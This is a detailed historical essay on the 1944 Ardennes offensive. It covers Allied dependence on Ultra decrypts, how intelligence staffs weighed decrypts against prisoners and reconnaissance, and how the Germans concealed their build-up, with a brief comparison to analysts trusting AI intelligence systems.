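# The 1944 Ardennes surprise, Allied reliance on Ultra decrypts, and the lesson for trusting AI analysis

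## The front in December 1944 and the reading of German ciphers

The Battle of the Bulge was a German offensive through the Ardennes, a region of forested hills and deep valleys in Belgium and Luxembourg. It began on 16 December 1944, ended in late January 1945, and was the last large German attack in western Europe. For years, Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had supplied Allied commanders with intelligence from decrypted high-grade German radio and teleprinter messages, under the name Ultra. On earlier fronts, Ultra had sometimes revealed a German plan before the fighting started. It gave no clear warning of the Ardennes offensive, and two German panzer (armoured) armies struck a line that the Allied command had thought safe enough to defend lightly.

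### The Allied front

In August 1944 the Allies broke out of Normandy and crossed France and Belgium faster than their supplies could follow. In September the advance stalled along the German border, where the defenders had short supply lines and the West Wall, a belt of concrete fortifications. On 18 October General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Commander, met his senior commanders at Brussels to decide whether to pause for the winter. *New Plans To Drive to the Rhine*, Charles MacDonald's chapter in the US Army's official history, gives their reasons for attacking instead. The Germans were losing about 4,000 men a day, and a pause would give them time to train new divisions, rebuild the West Wall and bring jet fighters into service. The commanders aimed only to clear the ground west of the Rhine and, if possible, get a footing on the far bank.

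The US Third Army attacked on 8 November in driving rain, and the First and Ninth Armies followed about a week later. By early December the Allies had reached the Roer and Saar rivers and taken Strasbourg. They had probably inflicted two or three casualties for each one they suffered, but they had not broken the German armies west of the Rhine or crossed the river. The First Army could not even risk crossing the Roer, because the Germans held dams upstream and could flood the valley behind any force that got across. On 13 December it sent its V Corps against the dams. Farther south, the Third Army was preparing a new attack on the Saar for 19 December, and a general offensive was to follow early in 1945.

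The Ardennes lay between these two concentrations, and VIII Corps held most of it. Hugh Cole's official account, in the chapter reproduced in the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, describes a corps of 68,822 men on the eve of the attack. Two of its three infantry divisions, the 4th and the 28th, had some 9,000 battle casualties to replace after fighting in the Hürtgen Forest. The third, the 106th, had just arrived from the United States and finished taking over its positions on 12 December. Part of an untried armoured division filled a gap. The three infantry divisions covered about 85 miles, roughly three times what American doctrine assigned to such a force.

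Other historians give different lengths for the line. MacDonald gives the corps about 80 miles. The Army historian Forrest Pogue gave 70 miles in *The Winter Counteroffensives* (1954) and 70 to 90 in a 1980 talk, *The Ardennes Campaign*. Roger Cirillo, in the US Army Center of Military History's campaign history *Ardennes-Alsace*, counts four divisions along 88 miles, so he seems to include the inexperienced 99th Division of the neighbouring V Corps. On any of these figures, the defence amounted to a string of strongpoints with patrols between them.

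The commanders accepted a thin line in the Ardennes because better routes into Germany ran to the north and south, and they had too few divisions to attack there and be strong everywhere else. The few good roads in the Ardennes wound through forest and gorges, and winter would make them worse. German armies had come that way in 1870 and 1940, but in better weather and against weak opposition. Eisenhower remarked that the troops were getting stretched and that a "nasty little Kasserine" might follow, a reference to an American defeat in Tunisia in 1943, but he left them where they were. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, toured the sector in October and thought it looked thin, but the commanders told him the Germans would not come through there.

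After the battle, people called the thinly held VIII Corps front "a calculated risk." Cole thought the risk was no more precisely calculated than the one any commander takes when thinning a quiet sector to attack elsewhere. The line was thin chiefly because the Allies were on the offensive, and it would probably have been thin even without Ultra decrypts. Intelligence could, however, have persuaded someone to reinforce it in time.

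### The chain of command

The people who had to be persuaded sat at several levels, each with its own intelligence chief, or G-2.

- **SHAEF** (Supreme Headquarters Allied Expeditionary Force): Eisenhower; G-2 Major General Kenneth Strong, a British officer.
- **21st Army Group**, in the north: Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery; intelligence chief Brigadier Edgar Williams, an Oxford historian.
- **12th Army Group**, in the centre: Lieutenant General Omar Bradley; G-2 Brigadier General Edwin Sibert.
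- **First Army**, under Bradley: Lieutenant General Courtney Hodges; G-2 Colonel B. A. Dickson.
- **Third Army**, under Bradley: Lieutenant General George Patton; G-2 Colonel Oscar Koch.
- **VIII Corps**, under Hodges: Major General Troy Middleton, with his own corps G-2 section.

Bradley commanded almost three-quarters of a million men on a 230-mile front. He wrote later that he could not even scan the estimates of subordinate units and relied on Sibert and the army commanders to warn him. Pogue interviewed several of the intelligence chiefs between 1946 and 1948 and concluded that they had cooperated very little. Sibert and Dickson in particular were rivals, each sure that his own information was better.

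### How an Enigma message became intelligence

Most Ultra intelligence came from messages enciphered on Enigma, a machine about the size of a portable typewriter. When a clerk pressed a letter, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired wheels and back again, and a lamp lit under the cipher letter. At least one wheel moved with every keystroke, so the same letter typed twice could come out differently. A second operator whose machine had the same settings typed in the cipher text and read the original off the lamps.

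The key was the group of shared settings that a printed list gave everyone on a network for the day. It specified which three of five wheels to use and in what order (60 possibilities), how to set the rings on the wheels, and which ten pairs of letters to join on the plugboard (about 150 trillion possibilities). The wheels could then start from any of 17,576 positions. Leaving the rings aside, that makes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ combinations. Harold Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, gives the larger figure of six sextillion; the total depends on which adjustments one counts. Either way, nobody could try all the settings one by one.

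The clerk handed the enciphered text to a radio operator, who sent it in Morse code. Allied listening stations wrote it down and passed it to Bletchley Park, where codebreakers guessed a phrase the message probably contained, such as a formal address or a routine weather report. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so they could slide the guess along the cipher text and discard every position where a letter lined up with itself. They set up the surviving match on a "bombe", an electromechanical device that ran through the wheel positions and stopped at those consistent with the guess. Polish cryptologists had built the first bombes before the war. A correct stop led to the day's key, which let clerks decrypt every message the listeners had caught from that network that day. A section called Hut 3 translated and annotated the army and air force messages and sent the results to commands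 in the field.

Breaking a key let the codebreakers read one network for one period, usually a day. The German army, navy and air force ran dozens of networks with separate lists of settings, so breaking an air force key did not reveal the settings of an army one. Each key required its own supply of intercepted messages and its own good guesses. Air force keys were the easiest to break because the operators used radio heavily and were careless. Breaking a key also took time. Deutsch mentions a message intercepted on 26 October 1939 whose setting the codebreakers found only on 17 January 1940. They became far quicker, but Ultra still gave only a partial view of the German command, because on any given day they read some networks late and others not at all.

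Allied codebreaking depended on intercepting radio signals. A distant listening station could not record a message sent by telephone or teleprinter cable, whatever cipher it used. German headquarters sent some of their highest-level teleprinter traffic by radio, using a different machine cipher called Lorenz, and Bletchley Park read part of it with the help of Colossus, an early electronic computer. But as the German armies in the west fell back into their own country, they could use the national telephone and cable network, and by the autumn of 1944 they were doing so.

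Traffic analysts record who called whom, on what frequency, when and how often, while direction finding gives a rough location for the transmitter. From these patterns, they can work out that three stations belong to one division, or that a headquarters has moved, without reading the messages. Traffic analysis therefore still works when codebreakers fail to find a key. Deutsch credits traffic analysis and direction finding, rather than decryption, with the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck* in 1941. But neither traffic analysis nor codebreaking can detect a unit that stays off the air, and false traffic can suggest a unit that does not exist.

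American codebreakers had also solved the machine cipher used by Japan's diplomats, and they called the resulting intelligence Magic. It included reports to Tokyo from Japan's ambassador in Berlin, some of them on long conversations with Hitler. Magic could therefore give some indication of Hitler's intentions even when German army radios were silent, at least to the extent that he chose to share them with an ally.

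Ultra's record in North Africa shows both why commanders trusted it and how it could mislead them. Erwin Rommel's detailed plan for the battle of Medenine, in Tunisia, reached Montgomery the evening before the attack, at about the same time as it reached Rommel's superior. Two years earlier, the British commander, General Archibald Wavell, had known from Ultra that Rommel had orders to wait until May. The decrypt was accurate about the orders, but Rommel attacked in March.

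### The attack of 16 December

Hitler had settled on the Ardennes by September. His forces were to break through, cross the river Meuse, and swing north-west to Antwerp, the port that Allied supply in the north was coming to depend on. That would cut off about a third of the Allied ground forces and, he hoped, split the coalition. Field Marshals Gerd von Rundstedt and Walter Model, who had to carry out the plan, thought Antwerp was out of reach and proposed a smaller encirclement around Aachen, but Hitler refused. Cirillo puts the first assault force at more than 200,000 men, with nearly 1,000 tanks and almost 2,000 guns, on a 60-mile front. The Sixth Panzer Army made the main effort in the north, the Fifth Panzer Army attacked in the centre, and the Seventh Army covered the southern flank.

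The attack tore open the VIII Corps front and destroyed two of the 106th Division's three regiments, but it did not go to plan. American troops held the high ground in the north, denying the Germans the best roads toward Antwerp, and the defence of St. Vith delayed them further. This pushed the weight of the offensive toward the road junction at Bastogne, which the 101st Airborne Division and other units held under siege until Patton's troops broke through on 26 December. *Victory in the Ardennes*, another of MacDonald's official chapters, places the farthest German advance within four miles of the Meuse, on Christmas Eve. The bulge in the American line was then almost sixty miles deep. The First and Third Armies counterattacked together on 3 January, met at Houffalize on 16 January, and had restored the old front by 28 January.

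The official total of American battle casualties is 80,987, with 41,315 during the German attack and 39,672 in the January fighting. Sources disagree more about the number killed. History Hit's *Battle of the Bulge in Numbers* lists 10,276 killed, 47,493 wounded and 23,218 missing, which add up to the official total. A lower figure of 8,407 killed, also widely cited, comes from a set of figures totaling 75,482, which matches SHAEF's February 1945 estimate for the First and Third Armies. The National WWII Museum's *The Battle of the Bulge* cites an official Army count of 19,246 dead. That count is probably broader, since the Army's official campaign for these weeks included the fighting in Alsace, and a later count would also include men first listed as missing or wounded. British losses were about 1,400.

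German losses are less certain still, because no complete count exists. MacDonald reports estimates from 81,834, the lowest German figure, to 103,900, the highest Allied one, while Cirillo cites later German research that puts the total at only 67,200. The fighting also killed at least 3,000 Belgian and Luxembourg civilians, according to the historian Peter Schrijvers, writing for the History News Network. Pogue estimated that the battle delayed the Allied timetable by four to six weeks. Germany lost reserves it could not replace.

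On the morning of 15 December, the operations briefer at SHAEF had nothing to report from the Ardennes. At 9:15 on 16 December, hours after the assault began, Bradley's staff still reported no change on the VIII Corps front. Bradley learned of the attack that afternoon while visiting Eisenhower. When Eisenhower's chief of staff reminded him that he had been wishing for a counterattack, Bradley replied that he had not wanted one this big.

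Pogue and Cirillo give different explanations for why commanders who had Ultra were surprised. Pogue could not discuss Ultra in the official account because it stayed secret until 1974. In a 1980 talk, he blamed "undue reliance on intercept material", which he thought had made intelligence staffs neglect prisoners, patrols and air reconnaissance. Cirillo puts more weight on commanders' belief, right up to the assault, that the Germans would not attack at all. That belief owed much to the commanders' own plans and confidence. Both explanations may be partly true, but they point to different remedies. The case now serves as a comparison for governments that use AI systems to collect, sift and interpret intelligence, because analysts may take the absence of a warning from a system with an excellent record as evidence that nothing is happening. An adversary that learned what such a system cannot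 detect could use that knowledge to hide its preparations for an attack, whereas the Germans of 1944 kept off the air without knowing that the Allies were reading Enigma.

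## How decrypts reached commanders and came to govern other evidence

### From Hut 3 to the morning briefing

A translated decrypt often meant little on its own, because the German officer who wrote it assumed the reader knew the units, the place and the previous day's messages. Hut 3 therefore added a commentary to each message, giving the background that sender and recipient probably had in mind. Van Doren (2005), in *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, draws this account from Ralph Bennett, who spent four years at Bletchley Park producing such reports.

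The notes were brief, and readers sometimes misunderstood them. *Synthesis of Experiences*, a post-war American study of Ultra in the field, now in the US National Security Agency's records, mentions a British adviser who wrote that a fuel depot "disposed of" a certain amount of fuel. Some of the Americans did not realize he meant that the depot had it on hand. Readers also could not always tell whether a map reference came from the German text or was an informed guess by someone in Hut 3, so they did not know whether to accept it or check it against the local geography.

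Bletchley Park gave signals a priority of up to five Zs and sent them by radio or teleprinter to a Special Liaison Unit (SLU), a small, mostly British detachment that deciphered them at the receiving headquarters. The SLUs answered to a parent unit at SHAEF, not to the generals they served. Those at army headquarters used one-time pads, sheets of random key that were each used only once. Pads were more secure than the Typex cipher machines at larger headquarters, but a machine station could handle at least three times as much traffic with the same staff, and poor radio conditions garbled pad messages more. The rule requiring armies to use pads dated from North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun an army headquarters. It was still in force in 1944, so the headquarters nearer the fighting had slower service.

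An SLU normally delivered decrypts four times a day, but it delivered those marked with four or five Zs immediately. At an American headquarters, the decrypts went to an Ultra representative, an officer who had trained at Bletchley Park and worked under the G-2. General Marshall had set out this arrangement in a letter to Eisenhower in March 1944. About 28 officers held these posts over time. Two were career soldiers, and lawyers were the largest group among the rest. British headquarters had no such specialist, and their ordinary intelligence staffs handled the decrypts.

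The representatives wrote reports on their work in May 1945, and Howe's *American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe* (2010) prints long excerpts. Lieutenant Colonels Charles Murnane and Samuel Orr described the routine at Bradley's 12th Army Group. At 9:45 each morning, right after the ordinary briefing in the war room, Bradley, his senior staff and the commander of the Ninth Air Force went to a closed room where the two officers presented the last 24 hours of decrypts. Sibert or his intelligence branch chief then picked out what Ultra and the other sources suggested about German intentions, and Bradley talked through his plans. The section heads had a second briefing at 11:30. Each message stayed in a folder for 48 hours before the staff burned it.

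Hut 3 explained individual messages but did not write assessments of what the Germans were going to do. Only one of the representatives objected to this. Marshall's letter gave the representatives the job of evaluating Ultra and helping to combine it with other intelligence, under the G-2's control, and the service ministries in London also did some of this work. The arrangement made sense because a field headquarters had prisoners, patrol reports and photographs that Bletchley Park did not. But a general could receive a hundred well-annotated signals without any assessment of what they meant together from the people who had read them all.

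Hut 3 sent armies what bore on their own front but reserved much of the wider material, such as German estimates of Allied intentions, for the army groups. Representatives at army level had what the NSA *Synthesis* calls a "chronic hunger" for news of other fronts, and depended on summaries from their colleagues at army group.

### The warning of the Mortain attack

Under the security regulations, recipients could treat Ultra as reliable and act on it, but new users still hesitated. Major Warrack Wallace, who was attached to Third Army in the late summer of 1944, wrote that anyone who was not gullible would at first think it too good to be true. A headquarters usually came to trust Ultra after a case it could check for itself. For Patton's Third Army, that case was Mortain. For Ninth Army, it was the siege of Brest, where its Ultra representative told the commander that other sources' estimates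 of the garrison were 50 per cent too low, and the count of prisoners proved this within a week.

Third Army had gone into action on 1 August 1944, advancing south and west out of Normandy through Avranches, where a few roads carried the whole army and its supplies. Its Ultra representative, Major Melvin Helfers, had never briefed Patton. He gave typed reports to Koch, the army's intelligence officer (G-2), who had kept him and the British signallers out of sight because Patton had got on badly with their predecessors in Africa and Sicily. Shwedo's *XIX Tactical Air Command and Ultra* (2000) reconstructs the events of 6 August from the signals, Patton's diary and Helfers's papers.

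The morning's traffic included a reply from the German fighter command in France, telling the army that it could not support an operation as requested because doing so would take 1,000 aircraft in one day over a limited area. The reply did not describe the operation, but it was plainly large. In a message at 19:12, the 2nd SS Panzer Division asked for night fighters to protect its attack toward St. Hilaire, a town on the way to Avranches, and for day fighters on the 7th. Another signal twenty minutes later listed the order in which four panzer divisions would attack westward, and a further message named Mortain as the first objective. Helfers remembered the head of the SLU coming to his tent at about eight with a long signal in which Hitler ordered the armour to take Mortain and cut the American supply route.

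Helfers drew all of this on a map and woke Koch, who agreed that Patton should see it immediately. They took it to Patton's quarters, where Patton asked for Koch's opinion before acting on the decrypts. Koch replied that the source was genuine and that the messages fitted everything else known about the Germans. Patton then telephoned the commander of XX Corps, whose divisions were passing through the threatened sector, and told him to halt and face east. In his diary, Patton called the warning a rumour from a secret source. He thought it "a German bluff to cover a withdrawal", but had stopped three divisions near St. Hilaire "just in case something might happen".

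The Germans attacked early on 7 August and retook Mortain. Overnight the American air commanders had arranged to send fighter-bombers, some armed with rockets, which caught the panzer columns on the roads when the fog lifted. The German Seventh Army reported that its attack had been at a standstill since 13:00. The 35th Division, one of those Patton had halted, fought in the battle under First Army, while the rest of Third Army kept moving through the gap.

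Helfers told much of this story thirty and forty years later, and his memory was not perfect. He claimed that no other representative in an American army briefed the commander in person every day, but Major Loftus Becker of Ninth Army reported in 1945 that he had done so. Patton's diary does confirm the main points: the warning from a secret source, the direction of the attack, and the order to halt. The diary also gives a fair idea of how useful Ultra was to Patton at that stage. He took an easy precaution on a warning he only half believed, and he was lucky to have a corps close by, since the explicit messages came only hours before the assault.

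That same night Patton told Helfers to come to his trailer at seven every morning until further notice, starting the next day, to go through the past day's decrypts. Captain George Church, who took over from Helfers in 1945, also heard that the special briefing began with the attack toward Avranches. By September Wallace was writing that Patton never passed up a briefing. If Patton missed the meeting, he was briefed later in his caravan.

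Mortain gave commanders good reason to think that when Hitler ordered a large armoured attack, the orders and the requests for air support would go out by radio and Ultra would pick them up in time. That was true in August, when German divisions were moving across France, far from secure telephone lines.

### Three headquarters, three methods

At 12th Army Group, the officer who kept the order of battle read every decrypt. Each day he went through the messages with Murnane and Orr and compared them with new identifications from prisoners and other sources. In their words, he could "guide the interpretation of open sources", meaning every source other than Ultra. He could also set the tone of the regular intelligence summaries and block reports that contradicted Ultra. This made the work fast and consistent. When a prisoner named a division that Ultra had already located, the officer could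 release the fact at once, citing the prisoner as the source. But this arrangement also left the headquarters without an estimate of German forces from anyone who had not seen the decrypts.

Koch deliberately kept such an estimate at Third Army. A Captain Gerber ran the order-of-battle team there, and three Ultra representatives in turn asked Koch to let him see the decrypts. Koch refused, partly for security and partly because he wanted to use Ultra to check a picture that Gerber had compiled only from other sources. Wallace described one morning when the staff announced that they had identified five German divisions facing the army, after patient work with prisoners and captured documents. At the Ultra briefing that followed, Koch pointed out that the decrypts had already placed two of the five a week earlier, two more three days earlier, and the fifth the day before.

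Having Gerber's team work without Ultra looked like wasted labour, and Church, who otherwise praised Third Army, thought the order-of-battle officer should have had access to it. But because the team had not seen Ultra, its agreement with Ultra was real confirmation. Any disagreement would also have shown as a mismatch between the two maps until Koch resolved it. Koch saw both maps, and the method did not require him to believe Gerber's when they differed. *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944* (Quinn, 2013) attributes the warning Koch gave Patton that month to Koch's use of all sources and Patton's trust in him. Separating the sources may have helped, but a single success cannot show how much.

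First Army had no comparable system. When Lieutenant Colonel Adolph Rosengarten arrived as its Ultra representative in May 1944, Dickson took the decrypts to the commanding general and the chief of staff himself, twice a day, "unsorted, unedited and without comment". Rosengarten saw them after everyone else. He began keeping records and plotting a map, which he used to show Dickson that the staff had overlooked a good deal. Dickson then let him sort the signals and later edit them. By the start of the Ardennes offensive, Rosengarten was writing a twice-daily summary of whether the situation had changed and why, but Dickson still read it to General Hodges himself.

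For months, First Army received accurate decrypts but got less out of them than it could have, because a single message can rarely be understood on its own. Other readers with little else to do would pick out one that looked important and rush it to the G-2 before anyone had studied it. Pogue adds that Dickson distrusted any intelligence from outside his own headquarters and put Rosengarten on the regular staff, where Rosengarten often had other duties. When Rosengarten asked whether the army was making the best use of Ultra, he was told that he was criticising the command. He still judged that Ultra had mostly settled the important questions, and that relying on it alone would have been foolhardy.

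Van Doren concludes from these procedures that the staffs could hardly have relied too much on Ultra, since they needed other intelligence to make sense of the decrypts. The reports show that the staffs looked at prisoners' statements and air reconnaissance every day, but not that such evidence could prevail when Ultra failed to support it.

### Ultra as "guide and censor"

The NSA *Synthesis* found that Ultra had been worth more as an influence on the reading of other intelligence than as a separate source. It was "the guide and the censor" to the conclusions that staffs drew from everything else, and it helped them pick the correct items out of a mass of reports from prisoners, agents, patrols and aircraft. The representatives also had to "kill", as far as they could, any item that Ultra showed to be wrong, and to correct summaries before these went down to the corps, whose staffs were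 not allowed to know that Ultra existed.

Judging other evidence against decrypts often worked very well. Agents kept reporting large German forces in the Colmar pocket, a German-held area in Alsace. Decrypts contradicted them, so the US Seventh Army was able to save most of its strength for a later offensive. In Normandy, a captured fighter pilot said his unit was based near the town of Essay. The intelligence officer of an American air wing knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, so he assumed the name was a mistake and proposed bombing Lessay. The Ultra representative at the next headquarters up remembered one decrypt that placed fighters at Essay and nearby Lonrai, and another reporting that the Germans had ploughed up the airfield at Lessay. He had the wing hold off and asked for photographs, which showed airfields at Essay and Lonrai and a third, at Barville, that Ultra had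 not mentioned.

In the Essay case, the decrypt kept the staff from misreading a prisoner's report and led to a fresh search that found something new. At Colmar, the decrypts directly contradicted the agents. Staffs also rejected reports merely because no decrypt supported them, which was riskier. Twice, Third Army's order-of-battle team placed divisions in France that Ultra had last located in Italy. Someone at the special briefing remarked that no decrypt had shown them leaving. The divisions were still in Italy, and the team had been misled by prisoners who had moved from them to other units. In August 1944, after the landings in southern France, the commander of the Seventh Army had to decide whether to chase the retreating Germans at the risk of an attack on his flank from the Alps. Ultra gave no sign of one, so he went ahead, and no such attack stopped him.

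Staffs thus learned from experience that the absence of evidence in Ultra decrypts was informative too. Habitually relying on that absence could keep them from assessing other sources independently.

1. A prisoner reports a new division opposite a quiet sector. Prisoners are often wrong, and no decrypt mentions the division.
2. The analyst discounts the report and leaves it out of the summary. Another prisoner's report, which matches a decrypt, goes in.
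3. The representative wants to pass on a fact from Ultra without giving away the source. He orders reconnaissance of the spot, or works the fact into the summary as a piece of reasoning.
4. The summary reaches readers as the product of prisoners, patrols and photographs. All of these agree with one another, and a reader cleared for Ultra sees that they agree with Ultra as well.
5. The reader takes the agreement as confirmation, though the analyst produced it by choosing reports that agreed. Confidence in Ultra rises, and the next unsupported report has a harder time.

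Some invented figures show why nobody would have noticed the harm in dropping every report that Ultra did not support. Suppose prisoners make a hundred reports of newly arrived divisions, of which twenty are true, and decrypts mention ten of those twenty. A staff following this rule drops ninety reports and is right about eighty of them, so the rule looks reliable. The ten reports it keeps are true but add nothing to the decrypts, and it has lost the ten true reports about divisions that Ultra had missed.

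Secrecy made such mistakes harder to correct. When the army struck out a prisoner's report that a corps intelligence officer believed, it could not tell him why, so he could not dispute the decision. Rosengarten also found it dangerous even to hint to a corps that it should expect an attack known only from Ultra, because its G-2 would insist on knowing the source. At Ninth Army, Becker read all the papers that passed through the situation room, took part in writing every estimate, and usually drafted or outlined the paragraph on German reserves in the daily report. Readers who had never heard of Ultra would have taken that paragraph for ordinary staff work.

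The NSA *Synthesis* gives ten examples of Ultra in use, all of them successes. It draws mainly on the representatives' accounts of their own service, which would seldom have recorded a true report that someone wrongly dismissed. The study therefore shows that Ultra governed the reading of other evidence and that this often helped, but not how often it did harm.

Some of the representatives saw the danger of relying too heavily on Ultra. One wrote that it was easy to lose touch with what other sources were producing and to believe that Ultra would supply everything. Shwedo quotes a warning from an American air force history of May 1945 that the codebreakers might read the order for an operation and miss the message that cancelled it. Pogue attributed the staffs' neglect of ordinary sources to the months in which the Ultra representative had handed them the story. Rosengarten, whose army was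 attacked first in the Ardennes, wrote in May 1945 that other sources had provided some clues to the offensive, but that nobody heeded them because Ultra had provided none.

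## How the Germans hid the build-up

Ultra gave so little warning partly because the German planners kept the offensive out of radio traffic. They also had to hide it from Allied pilots, patrols, agents and interrogators, and they invented an innocent reason for the movements they could not hide. The evidence suggests that they did this without knowing about Ultra.

### From Hitler's idea to the orders for secrecy

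Hitler ordered the Sixth Panzer Army formed on 13 September 1944, already intending to use it in a counteroffensive in the west, according to Pogue in *The Winter Counteroffensives*. About 25 September he told Alfred Jodl, the operations chief of the armed forces high command (OKW), to turn the idea into a plan. Jodl's staff compared five possible attacks, from Holland to Alsace, and on 11 October Jodl showed Hitler a draft that put the main effort through the Ardennes.

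The field commanders knew nothing of the plan until late October. On 22 October their chiefs of staff, Siegfried Westphal for Rundstedt and Hans Krebs for Model, went to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia to press for more divisions. Cole, in the chapters reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, says they first had to sign a pledge of secrecy, on pain of death, about an unexplained operation called *Wacht am Rhein* (Watch on the Rhine). Westphal had told Rundstedt about the plan by about 24 October, and on 27 October the two field marshals discussed their own versions of it with the commanders of the attacking armies. Hitler signed the formal directive on 1 November, and a courier delivered it the next night.

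Other accounts put the briefings slightly later. Pogue dates the formal briefing of Rundstedt and Model to 1 November, and a German account on the military history site EUCMH (2022) dates the army commanders' first instructions to 2 November. Whichever date is right, Rundstedt knew of the plan at least six weeks before the attack. Deming (1989), in *German Deception in the Ardennes*, is therefore wrong to suggest that Hitler kept him uninformed until the last moment.

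Deming reprints a translation of the central document of the deception, an order for deception and secrecy that Jodl issued in eight copies on 5 November. The next day OKW ordered the Sixth Panzer Army to move west between 7 and 25 November. Hitler had wanted to attack on 25 November, but Allied offensives tied down divisions he needed, and the approach marches burned more fuel than the quartermasters had expected. The Germans therefore had to keep the secret three weeks longer than planned.

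### What each measure hid, and from whom

General Hasso von Manteuffel, who commanded the Fifth Panzer Army, later listed the precautions in an account republished online as Manteuffel (2022). It is one of many that German officers wrote for the US Army soon after the war. Cole calls these officers involuntary, and later voluntary, historians in his preface to the Office of the Chief of Military History's *The Ardennes*. Manteuffel had reason to present the preparations as well run, but Jodl's order and Rundstedt's war diary confirm the main measures.

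Hitler personally chose the first officers to learn of the plan. In Rundstedt's and Model's headquarters, only the chief of staff, the operations officer, the quartermaster and one aide worked on it with the field marshal. Rundstedt's staff left it out of their regular war diary and kept a separate one without a secretary. At the Fifth Panzer Army, the first group had six members, including a clerk who handled all the correspondence but not the army's intelligence officer or signals commander. Corps commanders learned of the plan in late November, division commanders in early December, and the troops on the evening before the attack. As a result, Allied agents and interrogators could reach almost nobody who knew anything. The Allies also had fewer informants than before, since they had left behind the helpful civilians of France and Belgium.

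Manteuffel's rules banned any mention of the offensive by telephone or radio, so officers carried the orders by hand. They were forbidden to fly, because in 1940 an aircraft carrying two officers with the plan for the western offensive had force-landed in Belgium. Military and Gestapo agents watched the couriers and monitored the telephone and teleprinter lines. Staffs still used the telephone for ordinary business and some veiled discussion of the offensive. On 20 November, for example, Westphal rang OKW to ask for two divisions, arguing that he could release them in time for the "defensive battle", a cover name for the offensive. Allied codebreakers and traffic analysts had no access to messages sent by courier or cable.

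According to *Report No. 77*, a Canadian study of German war diaries, Rundstedt recognised on 3 November that the Allies were bound to notice troops moving to the western front. To hide at least the details, he imposed radio silence on every formation not already at the front. Troops on the move would normally have used their radios, so the silence defeated codebreaking, traffic analysis and direction finding together. Front-line units kept transmitting but were forbidden to exceed their normal volume, so that Allied listeners would not hear the surge in traffic that can precede an attack.

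To avoid air reconnaissance, the Germans relied on darkness and the forests of the Eifel, the hills on the German side of the Ardennes. Troops marched at night, stopped at dawn even if they had not arrived, and erased any tracks they had left beside the roads. By day they sheltered in woods and in villages too small to attract a photographic mission. They cooked over charcoal, which made little smoke, and hid their broken-down vehicles. Security detachments kept vehicle parks from growing beyond their normal size. Rundstedt still worried that the Allies would use flares to photograph the Eifel at night, as they had done earlier.

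American outposts could also hear engines, note new guns and question prisoners. The Germans allowed no motor vehicles within about eight kilometres of the front line, and horses pulled the guns and ammunition the rest of the way. On the last two nights before the attack, aircraft flew over to drown out the noise. Newly arrived batteries could not fire ranging shots and had to use the firing data of batteries already in position. From about 1 December Manteuffel cancelled patrols, because captured men might talk. His army also removed soldiers who came from Alsace, Lorraine and Luxembourg from the front as likely deserters. Hitler demanded a daily count of desertions, and Cole reports only five on the whole western front in the first twelve days of December.

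The Germans gave their headquarters false names to confuse Allied order-of-battle staffs, who tracked German formations through decrypts, prisoners and captured papers. In mid-November the staff of the Fifteenth Army took over the front east of Aachen from Manteuffel's staff. According to an entry in Rundstedt's war diary, the Fifteenth Army's staff then called itself "Gruppe von Manteuffel". Manteuffel's own staff took the name of a military police command, and the German commander in the Netherlands used the name "Fifteenth Army". Manteuffel remembered the Fifteenth Army keeping its own name, but the diary is the better evidence because it was written at the time.

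Some of the code names were poor because they hinted at the divisions' numbers. Model's staff called the 9th Panzer Division "Neunkirchen", which begins with the German word for nine, and the 116th "Hundertmark", which means "hundred marks". An alert Allied analyst who saw these names might have worked out which divisions they referred to.

Staffs also left some attacking units off their situation maps, even at the highest headquarters, which Pogue describes as a guard against slips. The omission would have limited what the Allies could learn from a captured map, or from a captured officer who had seen one. It probably also kept the units out of routine reports by staff officers who worked from the maps and did not know the plan.

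This secrecy hampered the attackers. Engineers could not properly examine the banks and water level of the river Our, which the Fifth Panzer Army had to cross, and assault companies attacked without a detailed description of the ground. Some batteries could not find their positions in the dark. Quartermasters learned of the plan too late to prepare for it, and they had stored supplies along or east of the Rhine, where the stocks looked defensive. The troops had trouble bringing those supplies forward after 22 December, when even single vehicles could hardly use the roads by day. Manteuffel still thought the secrecy was worthwhile, because he saw little chance of success without surprise.

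### A reason for what the Allies could see

The Germans used charcoal so that pilots would see no smoke to report. They could not hide the arrival of whole panzer divisions west of the Rhine, so they gave the Allies a false explanation for it. In his order of 5 November, Jodl set out the story that OKW expected a heavy Allied attack toward Cologne and Bonn before the end of the year. The Germans were supposedly gathering two reserves, one north-west of Cologne and one in the Eifel, to strike such a breakthrough from both sides. The cover names "Watch on the Rhine" and "defensive battle" fitted this story because they suggested that the Germans meant to hold their ground.

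The story accounted for most of the signs of an offensive:

| What the Allies could see | The false explanation | The real purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Panzer divisions refitting near Cologne | A reserve to counterattack an Allied breakthrough | The assault force of the Sixth Panzer Army |
| Fresh troops in the Eifel | A smaller reserve on the southern flank, made up of worn-out divisions | The main assembly for the attack |
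| Fuel and ammunition arriving along the Rhine | Stocks for a long defensive battle | Supplies for the advance to Antwerp |
| Road repairs in both areas | Preparations to move the reserves | Routes for the panzer columns |

Jodl ordered German forces to conceal their troops in the Eifel and exaggerate the number near Cologne. There, trains unloaded partly in daylight, crews repaired roads in plain view, and extra anti-aircraft guns fired where Allied airmen would notice them. On 20 November the Germans invented a Twenty-Fifth Army near Cologne with ten divisions, some of them real divisions from the Sixth Panzer Army. Small parties with radio sets posed as its headquarters, and signposts carried the invented names used in its radio messages. The real divisions were to slip south shortly before the attack, while the staffs left behind made the area still look full of troops.

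The cover story was convincing because much of it was true. A panzer army was assembling near Cologne, and the Allies were trying to reach the Rhine there. An analyst could locate a division correctly and still be wrong about its purpose. Most German commanders on the western front also believed the story, and thought it foolish of OKW to refuse to commit its reserves to the fighting around Aachen. If the Americans had captured one of these commanders, he could have repeated the false explanation in good faith. Manteuffel's staff also spread a rumour among their own troops of a spring attack to retake the Saar, and sent a well-known staff officer to that sector for two days to support it.

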